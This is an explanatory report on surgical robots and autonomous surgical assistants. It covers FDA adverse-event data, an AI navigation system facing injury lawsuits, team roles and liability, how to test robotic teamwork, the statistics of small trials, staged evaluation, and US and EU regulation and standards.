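Reports of device failures give some idea of what a team should prepare for. *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery* (Alemzadeh, Raman and colleagues, 2016) analysed 10,624 reports that the FDA received from 2000 to 2013, when surgeons in the United States performed about 1.75 million robotic operations. The reports included 144 deaths and 1,391 injuries. Surgeons controlled these robots, so the results do not predict how autonomous assistants will perform.

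| Failure | Reports | Reported consequences |
|---|---|---|
| Broken or burnt pieces fell into the patient | 1,557 | 119 injuries, 1 death |
| Electrical sparks or damaged instrument covers | 1,111 | 193 injuries |
| Instruments moved without a command or did not work properly | 1,078 | 52 injuries, 2 deaths |
| System errors | 536 | 330 operations switched to another method |
| Lost or poor picture | 275 | 145 operations switched to another method |

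System errors are especially relevant to safe stopping because they occur when the robot's safety mechanisms detect a fault. The stop may prevent an injury, but the team still has to finish the operation. In one case, an electronic part failed and the robot could not recover. The surgeon decided to operate the camera by hand instead of switching to another method. The operation became very long, gas escaped from the patient's body and the patient was injured. Alemzadeh and colleagues blame a combination of the fault, poor preparation and possibly the surgeon's decision.

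The reports cannot show how often robots fail or what caused each injury. Hospitals' own studies found malfunctions in about 3% of operations on average, roughly six times the rate in the FDA data. *Exploring robotic total hysterectomies*, a later series of 295 operations, found a rate of 3.4%, mostly problems with the console, monitor or camera. The kinds of problem reported also depend on the machine. *Adverse events associated with robotic-assistance in total hip arthroplasty* (Graefe, Kirchner and colleagues, 2024) found that 56% of 546 reported events in robot-assisted hip replacement were hardware failures during surgery.

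More recent concerns are about AI that guides the surgeon instead of moving an instrument. A Reuters investigation, reprinted as Tuoi Tre News' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026), examined TruDi, a navigation system for sinus surgery. In the roughly three years before the manufacturer added AI, the FDA received reports of seven malfunctions and one injury. Afterwards, it received reports of at least 100 malfunctions and other adverse events. At least ten people were injured between late 2021 and November 2025, and most of these reports alleged that the system had shown instruments in the wrong place inside the patient's head.

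Two patients who had strokes are suing, claiming that the AI contributed to their injuries. The company that now owns TruDi says there is no credible evidence of a causal link. As of February 2026, nobody had established that the AI caused any of the injuries. The rise in reports is a reason to investigate, but it may partly reflect wider use or more reporting. It is also unclear whether the AI affected the part of the system that was allegedly wrong, because the company advertised the AI as a way to identify anatomy and plan a path, while the injury reports mostly concern the location of instruments.

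### Who is in charge, and who is responsible?

*Evolving surgical teams* predicts that new staff will join the operating room, including operators who calibrate robots and fix faults, engineers who connect different systems, data scientists, and coordinators who monitor autonomous functions. Scrub nurses would supervise robotic assistants, and circulating nurses would manage robots that fetch supplies. The new roles could bring useful expertise, but with more people in the room, each might expect someone else to respond when a robot arm stops.

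The article raises the concern that AI will weaken the surgeon's authority by giving everyone more information and spreading responsibility for decisions. It proposes that the AI offer options, the surgeon choose one, and the rest of the team then receive instructions. It also proposes limiting some information to the main decision-makers. Restricting information this way conflicts with the article's suggestion that shared data could help other staff speak up. One person can be in charge of the plan even if everyone can see when the robot has lost track of the liver.

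Legal liability is less clear than the chain of command. Keenan, Kavanagh and colleagues explain in *Medicolegal aspects of robotic-assisted surgery* (2026) that the surgeon, hospital, bedside assistant and manufacturer may share liability, and that many countries have no settled precedent. After one US patient died from a missed bowel leak following a robotic hysterectomy, the verdict assigned 40% of the responsibility to the surgeon, 40% to a staffing agency and 20% to the hospital. In another case, a robotic arm allegedly moved by itself and cut the liver during a gallbladder removal. The case settled for $700,000, which does not establish whether the robot or its users were at fault.

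An autonomous arm would make such cases harder to judge, because control could pass between the software and several people within a minute. If the liver tore during a transfer of control, a court would need to know when the robot signalled for help, who accepted, and whether the arm let go before that person had a grip. The robot should automatically record these events, the force it applied and the commands it received. Otherwise, the case may depend on people's memories of a brief and stressful event.

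## How could a robot's fitness for teamwork be tested and approved?

An observer with a recording of an operation can count most of the things that make a robot a good or bad assistant. Suppose an autonomous surgical assistant holds the liver and passes instruments during a gallbladder removal. Its testers might use these measures:

| Measure | What to count | How the count can mislead |
|---|---|---|
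| Correct anticipations | Needs the robot meets before the surgeon asks | Any assistant does well in an easy operation |
| Wrong or premature actions | Movements nobody wanted, or nobody wanted yet | A robot that never acts early makes no such mistakes |
| Repeated requests | Requests someone had to make more than once | The count also falls if the surgeon gives up asking |
| Interruptions | Times anyone stopped work because of the robot | Observers may watch the surgeon and miss the nurse |
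| Exposure preserved | Share of the time the surgeon can see and reach the target | A firm grip can still hide the target, as in SimRetract |
| Time to take over | Seconds from the robot's call for help to a person's secure grip | People react faster when they expect a test |
| Recovery | Time from an unplanned event until the team is working safely again | A good team may recover in spite of the robot |

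Testers have to look at several measures together, because a robot can improve on one by getting worse on another. Suppose an operation has 40 needs that an assistant could anticipate. Robot A acts early 30 times and is right 24 times. Robot B acts early only 12 times but is always right. Robot A anticipates 60% of the needs and robot B only 30%. But if a correct early action saves 3 seconds and a wrong one loses 9, robot A saves 18 seconds overall (24 × 3 − 6 × 9) and robot B saves 36 (12 × 3).

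Testers should first set a limit on dangerous actions, then compare only the robots that stay within it, because harm to a patient shouldn't be added into this kind of sum.

Human assistants need to take the same test, since they also pull too hard and hand over the wrong tool. Observers in the room will know whether a person or a robot is assisting, which may affect their scores. Exposure is easier to judge fairly, because judges can rate camera images without knowing which of the two was holding the liver.

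### Why test the whole team?

A robot assistant's score depends partly on the surgeon it assists. The surgeon working with the suture-following robot nudged the thread towards its gripper, which a surgeon who had never used the robot might not know to do.

A robot can also help one team member while hindering another. If the surgeon works faster but the scrub nurse has to keep reaching around the robot's arm, the robot will still pass a test that times only the surgeon. *Evolving surgical teams in the age of artificial intelligence and robotics* recommends that trials measure team performance, usability and how easily people can interpret the system, as well as patients' results.

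The test should include people who have never worked with the robot, because hospital staff change often. A new scrub nurse could take over halfway through. The plan should also change without warning. For example, the surgeon could ask for an X-ray, the anaesthetist could tilt the table, or the team could have to switch to open surgery while the robot's arm is still holding the liver.

A few disturbances can considerably lower a robot's success rate. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *ActOR*, had a simulated humanoid robot fetch objects and clear away used supplies in two operating rooms. It succeeded in 50 of 60 ordinary trials, but in only 31 of another 60 in which the researchers made it stop short of its target, moved an object or spoiled its first grasp. A version that could not retry or change its plan succeeded in 28 of the ordinary trials and five of the disturbed ones.

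The separate results are more useful than the total. The robot succeeded in 15 of 24 trials in which it stopped short, but in only 5 of 18 with a spoiled grasp. The experiment did not test teamwork, because it assumed that nobody else was in the room, but testers could use the same method with a team. They could report results separately for familiar and unfamiliar staff, and for ordinary and disturbed operations.

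### What can a small trial show?

If a robot fails with probability p each time, its chance of succeeding n times in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. SRT-H succeeded on all eight of its test gallbladders. A robot that fails 31% of the time would have a 5% chance of doing the same, since (1 − 0.31)⁸ ≈ 0.05. The upper limit on SRT-H's failure rate is therefore about 31% at 95% one-sided confidence. The stricter two-sided interval used earlier extends to 37%.

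The limit falls slowly as the number of trials grows:

| Trials without a failure | Highest failure rate still compatible with the result |
|---|---|
| 8 | 31% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 50 | 6% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Showing that a robot fails less than once in 1,000 uses takes about 3,000 trials without a failure. A single failure raises the required number of trials to about 4,700. At four operations a day, 3,000 operations would take one operating room about three years.

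These calculations assume that the trials are independent and that the chance of failure stays the same. Neither assumption holds in surgery. Ten liver holds in one operation involve the same patient and surgeon, so they provide less information than ten holds in ten operations. The chance of failure can also change, because the surgeon learns from each failure and the manufacturer may change the software between trials.

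Testing too few teams is an especially serious problem. Suppose the robot regularly fails with one team in 20 because of how that team words its requests. If the testers recruit ten teams, there is a 60% chance (0.95¹⁰) that none of them words its requests that way, even if each team does 300 trials. The testers would need 59 teams for a 95% chance of including at least one that does.

Small trials are good at finding common faults. Twenty uses have an 88% chance of revealing a fault that occurs in one use in ten, but only a 2% chance for one that occurs in one use in 1,000. Small trials can also compare things that happen many times in each operation, such as repeated requests. For rare dangers, engineers have to rely more on limits they can test directly. They can use a machine to test an arm's force limit thousands of times without a surgeon, but they can't use one to test how a nurse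 reacts when the arm stops.

### From a digital replica to the first patients

IDEAL (Idea, Development, Exploration, Assessment and Long-term monitoring) is a framework for testing new surgical methods in stages, so that more patients receive a method only as the evidence for it grows. Marcus, Ramirez, Khan and 79 co-authors adapted it for robots in *The IDEAL framework for surgical robotics* (2024). They note that robots are hard to evaluate during development because they are complex, keep changing and may disrupt the wider system around them.

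IDEAL Collaboration's *The IDEAL Robotics Colloquium* (2024) groups preclinical work and early tests on patients together as stages 0 to 2a. Comparisons with existing methods follow, and then long-term monitoring. For a robotic assistant, the path might look like this:

| Setting | What it can show about teamwork | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Digital replica | Whether the robot copes with many room layouts and obstacles | How people react to the robot |
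| Mock operating room with a phantom | How a whole team talks, hands over tools and deals with a staged failure | Whether people act the same way when a patient is at risk |
| Cadaver | Whether hands, arms and instruments fit around real anatomy | How the team responds to bleeding or falling blood pressure |
| Live animal | How the robot, surgeon and anaesthetist work together when tissue bleeds and moves | How ordinary hospital staff manage, because the team usually knows the robot well |
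| First patients | How the team works when the risk is real | Rare failures, and how less carefully chosen teams manage |
| Comparative trial | Whether the robot is better than a human assistant | Very rare failures, and the effects of later software changes |

Researchers at Johns Hopkins University build digital replicas for the first of these steps (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2025, *TwinOR*). Someone films the operating room with a handheld camera for about 20 minutes, and each large piece of equipment for about two. A computer takes 40 to 50 hours to turn the video of the room into a three-dimensional model. Four cameras on the walls then record an operation, and software adds the movements of the staff and equipment to the model. The researchers can show the scene from any position, including that of a robot's head.

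The replicas of two rooms were accurate to about 1 to 2 cm for the rooms themselves, 3.5 cm for people's joints and 9 cm for equipment positions. This is enough to test whether a robot can find its way around the operating table, but not whether it can put a clip applier into someone's hand. The replicas also leave out small instruments and soft tissue. The simulated people follow recorded movements, so they don't step aside for the robot or stop work when it is in the way.

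The main advantage of a replica is the variety of conditions it can provide. In Health Data Management's *Johns Hopkins tests surgical robots in simulated operating rooms* (2026), Mathias Unberath, one of the researchers, explains that testers can judge a robot that follows a fixed plan largely by its precision. If a robot chooses its own actions, they also have to test it across the anatomy, events and rooms it may encounter. According to the article, hospitals would also need evidence of reliability across shifts, rooms and staff, and of what happens when the robot gets stuck.

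Results from a digital replica are more useful for choosing between versions of a robot's software than for predicting how often the robot will fail. In general robotics, *JoyAI-Sim* (2026) found a strong correlation between success rates in digital replicas and on real robots. But the correlation can be strong even if the real robot fails far more often than its replica.

The ActOR experiments show how tests in a simulated replica can miss problems. In a physical mock operating room, the robot put a bottle into a bin in 14 of 20 trials. Five of the six failures happened because the software missed the bottle or mistook it for something else. Such mistakes had caused only one failure in 60 simulated trials that also began with an object out of the robot's view. The tasks were not identical, but the difference is large enough to suggest that real objects were harder to recognise.

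Marcus and colleagues point out that later comparisons with human assistants have to allow for learning. When surgeons and assistants started working together, complications fell markedly over their first 15 operations. Researchers should report results for both the first 15 operations and later ones. If a similar pattern holds for robots, a trial that counts the early operations would partly measure unfamiliarity, but leaving them out would make the robot look better than it would be in a hospital where staff change every week.

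### What do regulators require?

In the United States, most surgical robots are class II (moderate-risk) devices. A manufacturer can usually get a new one cleared through the 510(k) route by showing that it is substantially equivalent to a device already on the market. A robot with no suitable predecessor can use the De Novo route instead. *Evolving surgical teams* suggests that more autonomous robots may have to move into class III, the highest risk class.

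The article also warns of "predicate creep", in which manufacturers add significant features to a device while still claiming it is equivalent to an older one. For example, a camera holder might first follow an instrument, then choose its own view, and later decide when to move tissue. Each change could look small, but together they would give the team a very different assistant. The article cites a study which found that recalls of AI devices mostly involved recently cleared products with poor clinical testing, often from the 510(k) route.

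A software change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness normally needs a new clearance. But since 2022, US law has let manufacturers submit a plan describing future changes and how they will test them. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again, as Moon Surgical can with ScoPilot.

This works well for a change such as more accurate tracking of an instrument. It is riskier if the update changes the timing of an arm's movements, because the software might pass every technical test and still surprise a nurse who knew the old timing. A plan for a robotic assistant should therefore include a test with teams that are used to the previous version.

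In Europe, most medical devices that use AI must comply with both the Medical Device Regulation and the AI Act. The law firm Taylor Wessing notes that only a narrow group of devices, which manufacturers can certify themselves, may fall outside the AI Act's high-risk rules. Under a regulation published on 24 July 2026, those rules start to apply to AI in medical devices on 2 August 2028.

According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a summary from another law firm, a manufacturer that has lawfully sold at least one unit of a model before that date can keep selling it without meeting the new requirements, unless the design changes significantly. The rule avoids forcing hospitals to replace working machines, but it gives manufacturers a reason to put off improvements.

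The high-risk rules come closer to covering teamwork than US clearance does. They require manufacturers to design systems that people can understand, override and stop. Hospitals must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A separate duty requires manufacturers and hospitals to support their staff's understanding of AI, though Cuatrecasas notes that it sets no required level.

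These arrangements could change again. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed simplifying the device rules, according to a European Parliament summary (2025). CPME (2026), which represents European doctors, wants the AI Act's requirements to keep applying to medical devices. The industry association MedTech Europe sees the reform as the next chance to resolve its objections to having to follow two sets of rules. RAPS's *EU Parliament's public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* reports that the committee largely kept the Commission's proposal. As of early December 2026, the reform was not yet law.

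### What do the technical standards cover?

The main international safety standard for surgical robots is IEC 80601-2-77, first published in 2019 and amended in November 2023. IEC (2023) covers mechanical hazards, indicator lights, ways of stopping the equipment and its stopping distance. It also has a section on usability, but none on team performance. IEC standards are recommendations, so their legal force depends on each country's rules.

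The standard uses the term "robotically assisted surgical equipment" because regulators felt that "robot" implied the machine was performing the operation. The committee agreed that the equipment only assists a surgeon, who keeps some control or supervision. This description fits a robotic retractor but leaves out the nurse who must work around the arm and the assistant who must take over from it. A draft of the next version, listed by EVS as *prEN IEC 80601-2-77:2026* (2026), still applies to the equipment's basic safety and essential performance.

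IEC TR 60601-4-1, the 2017 technical report that divides a machine's work into four functions, provides guidance but does not set criteria for passing. It would help testers establish what the surgeon still does, but not what the rest of the team needs to know.

Taken together, the laws and standards say more about the machine and its user than about the team:

| Matter | What the laws or standards address | What they leave to the hospital |
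|---|---|---|
| Stopping | The equipment needs safe ways to stop | Who may call for a stop, and who then takes the liver |
| Supervision | European rules will require competent people with authority over the system | Whether the supervisor is free to step in or already has both hands full |
| Training | European rules require support for staff's understanding of AI | Whether the whole team trains together, and how often |
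| Software updates | Regulators control significant changes | How staff on every shift learn that the arm now behaves differently |
| Usability | Designers have to consider the people who use the equipment | Whether a particular mix of regular and temporary staff can work with it |

Hospitals could address much of this by rehearsing with their own staff before the first patient. The arm would stop without warning while holding a model liver, and everyone who might have to take over would do so at least once. The hospital could repeat the exercise when new staff join or an update changes how the arm moves. A rehearsal would be far too small to measure how often a rare failure happens, but it would quickly show whether two people reach for the liver or nobody does.
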